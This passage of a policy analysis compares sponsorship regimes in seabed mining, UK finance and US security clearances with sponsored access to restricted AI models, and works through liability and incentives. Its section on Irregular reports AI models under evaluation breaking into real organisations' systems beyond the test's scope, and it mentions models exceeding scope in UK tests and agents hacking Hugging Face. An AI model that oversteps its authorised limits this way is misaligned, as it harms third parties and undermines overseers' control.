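The United States isn't a party to the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law. The Metals Company's American subsidiary has since applied to mine an area that partly overlaps NORI's and TOML's contract areas, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). If the application succeeds, The Metals Company could mine there under American law without a sponsoring state.

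Reuters' *TMC the Metals Company Inc. and Nauru Update Sponsorship Agreement* (2025) reports that Nauru will receive benefits once commercial production begins, whether NORI or another subsidiary of The Metals Company does the mining. A critic quoted in Island Times' *Nauru could earn millions after backing U.S. deep sea mining pathway* said the agreement encourages countries to breach international law. The agreement gives Nauru a financial reason not to object if the American subsidiary bypasses the Authority, though it doesn't show that Nauru has neglected its duty.

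Nauru has formal rules for vetting the companies it sponsors. The Republic of Nauru's *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* (2025) allow its regulator to request further information and commission an expert review of an application. They also cover consultation with the International Seabed Authority. Rules like these are part of what the Chamber requires, but a state must also enforce them against a company that may bring it income.

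The Chamber warned in 2011 about sponsors "of convenience". It feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in developing ones hoping for lighter regulation, so it held all sponsoring states to the same general standard. The Metals Company's structure resembles this pattern. But the convention also reserves areas for developing states and for companies they sponsor and control, so a company can have a legitimate reason to work with a small state.

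The Authority has responded slowly. In 2025 its Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI and TOML sued, and on 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued provisional orders. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), the judges required the Authority to follow due process and give both companies enough information to respond. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) points out that the orders don't decide who is right.

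Two days after the orders, the Council approved a five-year extension of NORI's contract (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority had found that NORI met all the renewal criteria. Several governments stressed that the extension would not affect the investigation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Council gave the commission until the end of its 2027 session to give the companies the relevant information. It also urged sponsoring states to report violations by their contractors and what the states had done about them, which suggests that the Council wasn't getting enough of this information.

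Due process protects a company from a mistaken accusation. But the Authority has no quick way to establish whether NORI broke the rules, and NORI keeps its exclusive exploration rights in the meantime.

### British appointed representatives

In the UK, a firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell or advise on financial products. An *appointed representative* can do so without its own authorisation if an authorised firm, the *principal*, appoints it. The principal takes responsibility for the representative by making the appointment, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator aims to tighten requirements on oversight of appointed representatives*.

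Section 39 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes the principal responsible for its representative's conduct as if the principal had expressly permitted it. If a representative persuades a customer to move a safe pension into a reckless investment, the principal is liable even if it trained the representative well and knew nothing about the sale. A sponsoring state that had been equally careful would not be liable for its mining company's conduct. But the principal is liable only for the business it accepted responsibility for, so a customer who bought something else from the same representative may have no claim against it.

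Principals have a poor record, even though paying for their representatives' failures should give them a strong reason to supervise. The FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* reports that principals on average generate 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. According to The Payments Association, principals and their representatives accounted for 61% of the value of claims to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme from 2018 to mid-2019, or about £671 million.

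These figures don't show how much of the harm came from poor supervision. A principal with 200 representatives probably has more customers than a firm with none, so it would attract more complaints even if everyone behaved equally well. The compensation figure also covers principals' own conduct. The FCA's reviews of firms are better evidence. Burness Paull's *Policy statement PS22/11 improvements to the appointed representatives regime* reports that these reviews found harm often occurs because principals check representatives inadequately before appointing them and oversee them poorly afterwards.

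The compensation claims also show that a guarantee may be worth little, because the scheme pays customers when a financial firm has failed and can't pay them. Authorised firms fund the scheme through a levy, so careful firms help pay for the failures of careless ones. The scheme resembles the trust fund the Chamber suggested for the seabed, and it protects customers better than a claim against a bankrupt principal.

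The FCA was particularly concerned about *regulatory hosting*, in which a firm takes on representatives as a business, usually for a fee. A host earns more by accepting more representatives, but it may know little about what each one does. The FCA also credits the wider regime with encouraging competition and giving firms access to the market.

Greensill Capital, a finance company that collapsed in March 2021, made the regime better known. One of its British companies was an appointed representative of Mirabella Advisers, an authorised firm. A parliamentary committee that investigated the collapse called for the regime to be reformed. The case is weak evidence that Mirabella supervised badly, because the FCA did not regulate much of Greensill's supply-chain finance business, and a principal is not responsible for unregulated business. But a customer who saw that Greensill had an authorised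 principal could easily have thought that someone was supervising the whole group.

The FCA issued tighter rules in August 2022, and they took effect on 8 December (*PS22/11*). Principals must now notify the FCA 30 days before an appointment takes effect and supply data on complaints and revenue, according to Forvis Mazars' *Confirmed changes to the Appointed Representative regime*. They must also explain why they are appointing the representative. This should make it easier for the FCA to notice a small firm that suddenly takes on dozens of representatives in a business it doesn't understand. The complaint figures predate these changes, so they can't show whether the changes worked.

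In 2025 the Treasury announced plans for further legislation that would require firms to get the FCA's permission before acting as principals, adding a check on the sponsor. Customers would also be able to take some complaints about a representative to the Financial Ombudsman Service when the principal was not responsible because the representative had acted outside the agreed business.

### American facility clearances

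A company that wants to work with classified US government information usually needs a *facility clearance*. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it by stating that the company needs the information for a particular piece of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most contractors, then assesses the company.

AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022) describes a facility clearance as an administrative determination that a company is eligible for access. The company's key managers must also get personal clearances. The sponsor therefore attests to the company's need for access, and the government judges its trustworthiness.

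Separating sponsorship from approval helps because a sponsor often wants the company's work. A contractor that needs an engineering firm to finish a missile on time may be tempted to overlook a manager's hidden foreign debts, but under the clearance system the contractor can't approve that manager. The government can also investigate people's histories and a company's foreign ownership more thoroughly than most contractors could.

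The government has good reason to refuse to share a secret with an honest company that has no use for it, because each additional company that holds the secret is another place from which it can leak. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a jobs site for cleared workers, lists the lack of a genuine need among DCSA's main reasons for rejecting sponsorships. Requiring a genuine need also makes it harder for a contractor to get clearances for its friends.

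A sponsor that described the work accurately has kept its word even if an engineer at the sponsored company later leaks a document. Sponsorship alone doesn't make the sponsor liable for the leak. The government does much of the supervision itself. For example, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) contacts newly cleared companies during their first year to check their security programmes.

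Clearing a company is slow. The Department of Defense's roadmap gives a company until day 20 to upload its documents, and its managers' forms and fingerprints follow by about day 45. Personal clearances then take an average of 80 days for Top Secret and 56 for Secret. If the investigations start on day 45, a company whose managers need Top Secret clearances would wait about 125 days in total. If the company has foreign owners, agreeing on measures to limit their influence can take about a year. DCSA declines to give an overall timeline, citing "many variables".

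Paperwork adds to the delay. In 2023 DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsorship packages and 70% of packages for new or upgraded clearances, according to JD Supra. Missing or incorrect information was a common reason, and the average clearance package took 2.5 rounds. *DCSA Updates Facility Security Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (McAllister, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports that DCSA responded by allowing companies fewer attempts before removing them from the queue. These rejections mainly measure how well companies fill in forms. We would need to know how often the companies DCSA cleared later mishandled secrets to judge how well it recognises untrustworthy ones.

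A large organisation can limit the burden by separating its classified work from everything else. Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics* notes that some companies set up subsidiaries only for US government business. AUECO's presentation suggests that a university could have a separate legal entity hold the clearance, if that entity is financially and legally independent enough. Most of the university would then avoid the security requirements, though setting up a new entity takes time and money.

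### The three regimes compared

| | Deep-sea mining | British appointed representatives | US facility clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A state | An authorised financial firm | A government agency or cleared contractor |
| What it attests | That it assumes responsibility under the convention | That it accepts responsibility for the representative's business | That the company needs classified information for its work |
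| What it must do afterwards | Pass and enforce laws, and assist the Authority | Oversee the representative and report to the FCA | Little as a sponsor, since the government checks the company's security |
| What it pays for | Damage caused by its own failures | The representative's failures in the agreed business, even if the principal was careful | Nothing merely because it sponsored the company |
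| Who judges trustworthiness | Mainly the state, while the Authority reviews the application | The principal | The government |
| Record so far | No commercial mining, and a slow response to suspected violations | High rates of complaints and large compensation claims | Long waits and many rejected applications |

### What carries over to AI access

Judging need separately from trust would carry over well to AI access. The university could state which of its ten laboratory members need the influenza model and for what, while the developer or an independent body decided whether to trust them. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cyber programmes, employers largely judge both need and trust for their own staff, even when they badly want them to have the model.

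An AI developer doesn't have DCSA's investigators, so it would still need to ask the university for facts about a scientist, such as whether she has broken safety rules. The university might leave out something embarrassing, but a false answer about a past violation is easier to check later than a vague endorsement.

Clearances would take too long for most AI access. A visiting scholar who stays for a year would spend about a third of it waiting if his approval took 125 days. That wait makes little sense if he only wants to query a model through an API, since the developer can close his account in seconds. A long check is easier to justify if he wants to download the weights, which the developer can't take back.

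Fast withdrawal also lets a developer suspend an account first and hear the user's explanation afterwards, which is a better order than in the NORI dispute. A wrongly suspended scholar may lose a few days of work, while a mining company with a ship and crew at sea could lose far more. But suspension doesn't remove answers the user has already saved.

AI access is also much easier to share. A user can lend out a login in a minute, while a mining company would struggle to hand over its ship and exploration area unnoticed. Seabed contractors report annually, but a university that checked its accounts that rarely could miss months of borrowed logins. A 30-day notice period like the FCA's would be manageable for a planned research project but too long for a hospital that needs a security firm during an attack.

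In Britain, principals were legally responsible for their representatives, but many still checked and supervised them badly. An AI developer therefore shouldn't treat a university's indemnity as evidence that the university supervises its scientists well. The developer could instead copy the FCA's reporting rules and ask each sponsor how many people it has vouched for, why, and how many cases of suspected misuse it has found. If a small institute suddenly vouched for 500 outsiders, the developer should ask whether the institute was selling its endorsement.

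Complaints would be less useful for spotting careless AI sponsors. A customer who loses a pension usually knows which firm sold the investment and can complain to it, but a company whose network has been hacked may never learn that the attacker used a restricted model, let alone who vouched for the attacker. So developers would have to rely more on their own monitoring and on test applications.

The seabed rule that care should increase with risk suits AI sponsorship. A university should supervise fine-tuning more closely than ordinary queries, and it should review its arrangements when a more capable model arrives. But a university has much less power than a state. It can discipline its employees, but it can't pass laws or send inspectors to a visiting scholar's home institution. It should therefore promise to supervise only what it can control, and the developer would have to supervise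 the rest or withhold that access.

Developers also need to watch for sponsors of convenience. If one university questions applicants carefully and another endorses anyone who pays a fee, malicious applicants will go to the second. The Chamber addressed this problem by applying the same general standard to every sponsoring state. AI developers could agree on minimum standards for sponsors, but each now sets its own, so a sponsor that one developer rejects may still satisfy another.

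## Who is responsible when a sponsored participant causes harm

A third party injured by a sponsored participant usually has no contract with the participant, the sponsor or the developer. To be compensated, they need a defendant who can pay and a legal claim that does not depend on a contract.

Suppose the visiting scholar at the influenza laboratory lends his login to a friend who works for a small veterinary company. The friend uses the restricted model to design an altered bird flu virus for a poultry vaccine. The virus escapes from the company's laboratory, and a neighbouring farm loses birds worth $5 million. The company is the obvious defendant because it let the virus escape, but it has only $500,000, so the farm would have to seek the other $4.5 million from someone else. The rules that follow are mostly American, and other countries' rules differ in detail.

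### The visiting scholar

The scholar broke the developer's terms by sharing his login. That gives the developer a claim against him for breach of contract, but it doesn't give the farm one. The farm would have to sue him for negligence and prove that he owed it a duty of care, that he failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss.

The scholar knew that the developer restricted the model because it could help someone make a dangerous virus, so a court might well find that he should have foreseen the danger. He would probably reply that he did not know what his friend was planning, or that the real cause was the company's poor containment.

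Even if the farm wins, a scholar with $30,000 in savings can't pay $4.5 million. Prosecutors might charge him or his friend with a crime, but a conviction wouldn't necessarily compensate the farm for the birds either.

### The university

If the university gave the developer an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's biology terms, the university has to cover claims that outsiders bring against the developer. The farm benefits only if it first wins against the developer. If the court finds that the developer owed the farm nothing, the indemnity may cover the developer's legal costs, but the farm gets no compensation.

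A university that only attested to facts could be liable if it said something misleading. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for a man although they knew of complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a pupil there said he assaulted her. The California Supreme Court held that people who write references must not misrepresent someone's character if doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. If the university had previously caught the scholar lending out his login and still called him "entirely reliable", the farm could cite this case, but it would have to persuade the court to extend the rule to property loss, because nobody was hurt.

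The court also pointed out that a former employer can avoid this liability by confirming only dates and job titles. So the endorsement that is safest for the university gives the developer the least information.

A university that promised to supervise may owe a duty to outsiders who depend on that supervision, although courts don't always recognise one. The farm would have to show that the university supervised badly and that proper supervision would have stopped the friend in time. The farm has a good argument if the technician reported that the scholar's account was active while the scholar was on a flight, and nobody acted on the report. The university's best defence is that only the developer could see the queries.

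An employer is also responsible for harm that its employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Under this rule, the university might be liable if the laboratory's technician had carelessly left a login on a shared computer. The rule probably doesn't help the farm in the visiting scholar's case, because another institution employs him and lending a login to a friend isn't really part of his job there.

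Courts can be reluctant to apply this rule even to real employees who misuse access their employer gave them. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor employed by the supermarket published the payroll data of about 100,000 of its staff, which he had been given to pass to outside auditors. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

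A public university may share its state's immunity from being sued. Many American states have partly given up that immunity, often with a cap on damages that could be far below $4.5 million.

### The developer

The developer could see the friend's queries, so the farm would argue that the developer should have noticed a change in their content or in where they came from. The farm would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted on those signs and that doing so would have prevented the loss.

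The developer would probably say that it relied on the university, and that it isn't responsible for what the friend and his company did. The second defence may well fail, because American law often doesn't excuse a defendant when a third party's wrongdoing was the risk the defendant should have guarded against. By restricting the model, the developer showed that it knew somebody might misuse it. It could argue more persuasively that the friend would have obtained the same design from an open model anyway.

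The farm might also argue that the model was a defective product. This could be easier in some respects than proving negligence, but courts haven't settled how product liability applies to AI. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing leaves open whether the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, count as a product, a service or something else. The prospectus also warns that the liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do. In any case, the farm never agreed to such a cap.

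### A government that approved the user

Suppose the university had access only because federal officials had put it on a list of approved organisations, as they did with Mythos 5. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence in many situations. But the Act's *discretionary function exception* excludes claims over officials' policy judgements. The Act also excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, which might include a mistaken assurance that the university was trustworthy.

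The farm would have a stronger case if officials had skipped a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine licensed by a federal agency. The family alleged that the agency had issued the licence without first receiving legally required test data. The Supreme Court let that claim go ahead because an agency has no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

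This gives the government a reason to keep its criteria for trusted partners vague. If officials aren't required to make specific checks, the farm can't easily show that they broke a rule. Published criteria with mandatory steps would help rejected applicants and make it easier to hold the government responsible for a careless approval.

Officials may be more exposed to legal claims when they use a model themselves. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with live internet access, and they went beyond the scope of the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 such events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. British law has let people sue the Crown for its employees' negligence since 1947, and a court can probably judge how officials ran a test more easily than whether they trusted the right organisation.

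### What AI laws require of a sponsor

The EU's AI Act creates a role for a party that stands in for a model's developer, not for a participant seeking access. A non-EU provider must appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the market there (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The EU already uses such representatives in other fields, including data protection and medical devices (Friedl 2025).

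The representative's job is mostly to check paperwork and deal with regulators. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54* explains that the representative must have the power to verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its obligations. The representative also keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and the EU's AI Office can approach the representative instead of the provider. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a representative with reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

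That last duty would suit AI sponsorship well, because a university that had to withdraw its endorsement and explain why would be more useful to a developer than one that quietly let a scholar's visit end. But the Act doesn't impose this duty on the university. The Act's list of whom it covers, reproduced by ETO AGORA, includes providers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not someone who only vouches for a user. The university might count as a deployer if its staff use an AI system under its authority, but its duties would then come from using the system. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research, so the influenza model might not be covered.

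For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover on authorised representatives that neglect their duties. Those duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*. For general-purpose models, the Act has a separate fining power that covers only the provider.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more to an injured person. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product's manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This helps victims who would otherwise have to pursue a distant defendant, but it still doesn't make a university liable for vouching for a user.

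California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on developers. It requires companies that train the largest models to report serious safety incidents to the state, and the biggest of them to publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The farm couldn't sue under these rules, although a court might treat a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of carelessness. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts its duties on developers and leaves enforcement to the state. Illinois' SB 315 may give sponsors duties, depending on how it defines the parties it covers, so a university there should check the definition before signing an endorsement.

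### The incidents at Irregular

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests AI models for several leading developers. In 2026, models it was testing broke into the systems of real organisations. The developers had chosen Irregular themselves, so it wasn't strictly a sponsored participant. But the incidents show what can happen when a trusted outsider with access to restricted models harms a third party.

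Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents affecting three organisations, the earliest in April, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the test machines were connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 30 July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described it as a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. OpenAI reported its own incident on 4 August and also attributed it to a misconfiguration in that environment. Meta also blamed Irregular's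 misconfiguration, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*.

Google was the last developer to confirm its involvement, saying in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July.

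In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts part of the blame. The company had given a simulated target a made-up name that turned out to belong to a real website, which it attributes to "human oversight". It says that all the public disclosures trace back to one underlying issue, but that doesn't tell us how many organisations were affected. To explain why the incident reveals little about the models' abilities, Irregular notes that the real website lacked several common security practices. A defendant might use the same fact to argue that the victim should bear part of the loss.

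Constantin seems right that much of this was a failure to manage a supplier, but managing a supplier is the customer's job. The developers chose Irregular and gave it models with weakened safeguards. Anthropic's review found that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known the machines were online. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers. This suggests the division of duties was unclear, as it is in the RUSI framework for outside evaluators.

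SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a related weakness in the contracts, which tend to cover a particular test but not the systems the tester runs it on. If the tester later finds a fault in those systems, the customer may have no right to learn whether the fault affected its own tests.

So far, the companies have responded mainly with fixes and promises. Irregular switched off the affected test, made sure the victims were told, and promised a white paper on safer testing. OpenAI said it would keep working with Irregular and review its own rules for outside tests. Irregular doesn't mention compensation in its account, and a critic quoted by The Record complained that an outside reader can't check anything in it.

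Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch. None answered. No lawsuit against Irregular appears to have been reported by mid-November.

The reported lawsuits come from campaigners rather than victims. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, covers one filed in September over a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the plaintiff, the non-profit LASST, accuses OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking law. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. Hugging Face isn't involved in the suit.

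In November, four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order against the companies. An order could make future tests safer, but it wouldn't compensate anyone whose systems the models broke into.

The victims might have a reasonable claim against both Irregular and the developers. Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that the developers or users who instruct an agent are liable for what it does. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for an unforeseen result. Irregular gave the instructions in these tests but says it never told the models to attack the real website, so each company could argue that it was the innocent party.

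### Why a sponsor may check too little

Suppose a university could run an extra check on a scientist before vouching for her. The check costs *c*. It would reduce the probability of a disaster from *p₀* to *p₁*, and the disaster would cause harm *H*. The check is worth making for society if it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

H(p₀ − p₁) > c

The university may not have to pay for that harm. Let *q* be the chance that somebody holds it to account after a disaster, and *A* the most it can pay. If the university cares only about money, it makes the check when

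qA(p₀ − p₁) > c

Suppose the disaster would cause $1 billion of harm and the check lowers its probability by 0.0008. The check costs $50,000. The university has a 50% chance of being held to account and can pay at most $20 million.

The check reduces expected harm to society by $1 billion × 0.0008 = $800,000, which is 16 times its $50,000 cost. It reduces the university's own expected losses by 0.5 × $20 million × 0.0008 = $8,000, so the university loses $42,000 by making it. Under these assumptions, the university would pay for a check only if it cost no more than 1% of its value to society.

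These numbers are invented, and they leave out motives other than money. Most universities would be horrified to have helped someone cause a disaster and would fear for their reputation. The model shows only that the threat of paying damages adds little to those motives.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the classic analysis of the gap between *A* and *H*. A party is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for all the harm it could be held liable for. Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance. It also takes part in risky activities too often, because somebody else bears part of the risk. Even a substantial company can be judgment-proof in a disaster. For example, ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025.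 If a sponsor could pay that much, the check would save it $32,000, which is still less than the check costs.

The other problem is that *q* may be low. Before anyone can hold the university responsible, the victim has to learn that somebody used a restricted model, trace the account and prove the university's fault. If the chances of these three steps are 70%, 90% and 80%, *q* is about 50%. But the first chance could easily be much lower. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed that its models had broken in. If only 10% of victims learnt that a model was involved, *q* would fall to about 7%, and the check would save the university only about $1,150.

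Lowenstein Sandler points out the same problem with evidence. The party that caused the harm held the main records and checked them only after another company's incident became public. A sponsor or developer that doesn't check its records may therefore be less likely to be held accountable.

The legal rule also affects the university's incentive to check. Under *strict liability*, a sponsor pays for the harm even if it was careful, so checking saves it only the reduction in expected damages, as in the model. Under a negligence rule, a sponsor that checks properly owes nothing. Shavell found that this can give a judgment-proof party a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.006 without the check and 0.0052 with it. Under the negligence rule, a university that skips the check can expect to pay 0.5 × $20 million × 0.006 = $60,000 in damages.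 If it makes the check, it expects to pay none, so the $50,000 check is worth making.

But this advantage depends on how strictly courts treat causation. If the victim must also prove that the check would have prevented the disaster, the university pays only when the check would have worked, and its incentive drops back to $8,000. The seabed rules for sponsoring states include a similar requirement and leave the same kind of gap.

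### When it makes sense to hold the sponsor liable

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman gives four conditions under which the law should penalise someone who could have blocked another person's wrongdoing. Punishing the wrongdoer must not be enough, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to act. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the wrongdoing reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a way round. Finally, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

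A university meets the first two conditions fairly well. A scholar with $30,000 can lose little more than that in a civil claim, however much harm he does, and the university gains from his research. The third condition is doubtful, because a rejected scholar may find a less careful sponsor or use an open model. Whether the university meets the fourth depends on the type of wrongdoing. It can easily find out whether the scholar has lent his login before, but it needs the developer to tell it what he asks the model.

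The developer sees what the scholar asks but doesn't know him, so it would make sense to hold the university liable for making misleading endorsements and neglecting warnings, and the developer for ignoring suspicious use. Feldman and colleagues divide the tasks similarly.

### Testing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to raise *q* or *A*. With the other numbers unchanged, *A* would have to reach $125 million for the university to break even on the check.

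| Remedy | Expected saving from the check | Enough to pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8,000 | No |
| A public register makes every harm traceable to its sponsor | $16,000 | No |
| After a harm, the university also loses access worth $50 million to it | $28,000 | No |
| The university forfeits a bond of $125 million after a harm | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| An insurer covers the full $1 billion and lowers the premium for a university that checks | $400,000 | Yes |
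| The developer is liable for whatever the university can't pay | $8,000 for the university, $392,000 for the developer | Yes, for the developer |
| A surprise test, with a 10% chance each year, leads to a $1 million penalty if the university skipped the check | $100,000, plus the original $8,000 | Yes |

The last remedy, a surprise test, works because the university can lose money even if no harm occurs. A penalty imposed only after a harm has to be enormous, because the check changes the probability of that harm by only 0.0008. A surprise test can catch a university that skipped the check even if the scientist is honest. The developer could run one using an application from an invented visitor.

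The penalty for failing such a test could be loss of the right to sponsor. Suspending a university for a few months might easily cost it $1 million in delayed research, and the developer wouldn't have to go to court. The main drawback is that honest scientists would lose access because of an administrator's mistake. A developer could reduce this harm by refusing new endorsements but letting existing users keep their access, unless it had reason to doubt them too. Feldman and colleagues also warn that a developer may hesitate to revoke access for fear of losing business to competitors. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on minimum penalties, although such an agreement might raise concerns under competition law.

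A *bond* is money that the sponsor sets aside in advance and forfeits if it fails to meet its obligations. It guarantees that the money exists, which is useful when a sponsor has few assets. But a bond large enough to change the university's behaviour would be expensive. At 4% a year, a $125 million bond would cost $5 million a year, while the check in the example produces a net benefit of $750,000. The bond would have to lead to about seven such checks a year to be worthwhile. A $1 million bond that the university forfeits for failing a surprise test would cost $40,000 a year and might achieve more.

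*Insurance* makes more money available to victims, but it can also make the sponsor less careful, because the insurer pays. This remedy therefore depends on the insurer finding out whether the university makes the check and setting the premium accordingly. Insurers have little experience of AI disasters to base their prices on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the lack of data on the frequency and size of losses as a basic obstacle. It recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify how well companies manage AI risks, which would give insurers a basis for setting premiums.

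The largest losses may be uninsurable. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that act, each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. A pool of AI developers and sponsors could pay victims far more than a single university could. It would also make each member pay for the others' mistakes, so it should charge careless members more.

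*Shared liability* lets the victim claim the full amount from either the university or the developer, which helps because the developer can probably pay more. If the university could pay only $20 million of a $1 billion loss, the developer would risk paying the other $980 million. It would then have good reason to pay for the university's check of the participant, or to refuse endorsements that came without one. An indemnity from the university wouldn't remove that incentive, because the university could reimburse only $20 million. But when the university can afford the whole loss, an indemnity shifts all of it to the university and leaves the developer little reason to care about the check. The law could prevent this by making the developer bear a fixed part of every loss.

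Limiting the number of people a university may sponsor could improve its checks, because a laboratory head can know ten people well but not 500. It would also stop the university from backing thousands of endorsements with the same $20 million. It wouldn't change the university's incentive to do any single check well. It would be better to tie the limit to the number of staff who supervise the participants than to set one limit for everyone, because 100 people might be too many for a small institute and too few for a large university.

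A *public register* of sponsors would help victims find out whom to sue, but the table shows that even perfect tracing would only double the university's incentive. A register might do more through reputation, because developers could compare sponsors if it listed how many endorsements and reported cases each university had. It shouldn't name individual scientists, because that would give spies and thieves a list of people to target. The register might also discourage honest reporting if readers treated every reported case as a failure by the university.

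Victims also need someone to tell them that a model was involved. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's systems and reach their own. The farm has no such contract, so it could count on being told only if the law required the developer or sponsor to notify injured outsiders.

### Would strict liability leave only large institutions?

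If sponsors were strictly liable, the farm would not have to prove that the university was careless. Critics object that only large institutions would then be willing to sponsor anyone. A claim over one dishonest visitor could bankrupt a research institute with 20 scientists and $2 million in assets, even if the institute had checked that visitor as carefully as anyone could. A university with a large endowment could survive the same claim. Independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries already have trouble finding a sponsor, and they would then depend even more on a few famous institutions.

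This objection is persuasive for careful small institutes, but it doesn't account for careless ones. Suppose a company with $10,000 in the bank sells endorsements for a fee. If each endorsement carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and the company has a 50% chance of being held to account, its expected loss is only $5 per endorsement. It can also close after the first claim and reopen under another name. Strict liability could therefore drive out the small sponsors that worry about surviving, leaving large institutions and small sponsors with little to lose.

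Requiring sponsors to have a minimum amount of assets or insurance would keep out the company selling endorsements, but also many honest institutes. A negligence rule with a short list of required checks would be easier on those institutes, because one that made and recorded the checks would know it owed nothing. The farm would then need another source of compensation, such as a fund that developers pay into. This seems fairer than leaving the loss with the farm, because developers earn money from access and can spread the cost over all their customers.

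Small institutes could also sponsor people jointly, sharing an insurance policy and an office that vets applicants. If 25 institutes split the cost of a $50,000 audit of their common procedures, each would pay $2,000. The shared office would know less about each scientist than her own laboratory does, so it should still ask someone who has worked with her. Liability alone may not make the office careful, so the developer should also test it occasionally with a fictitious applicant. Many British financial firms were liable for their appointed representatives and still supervised them badly.
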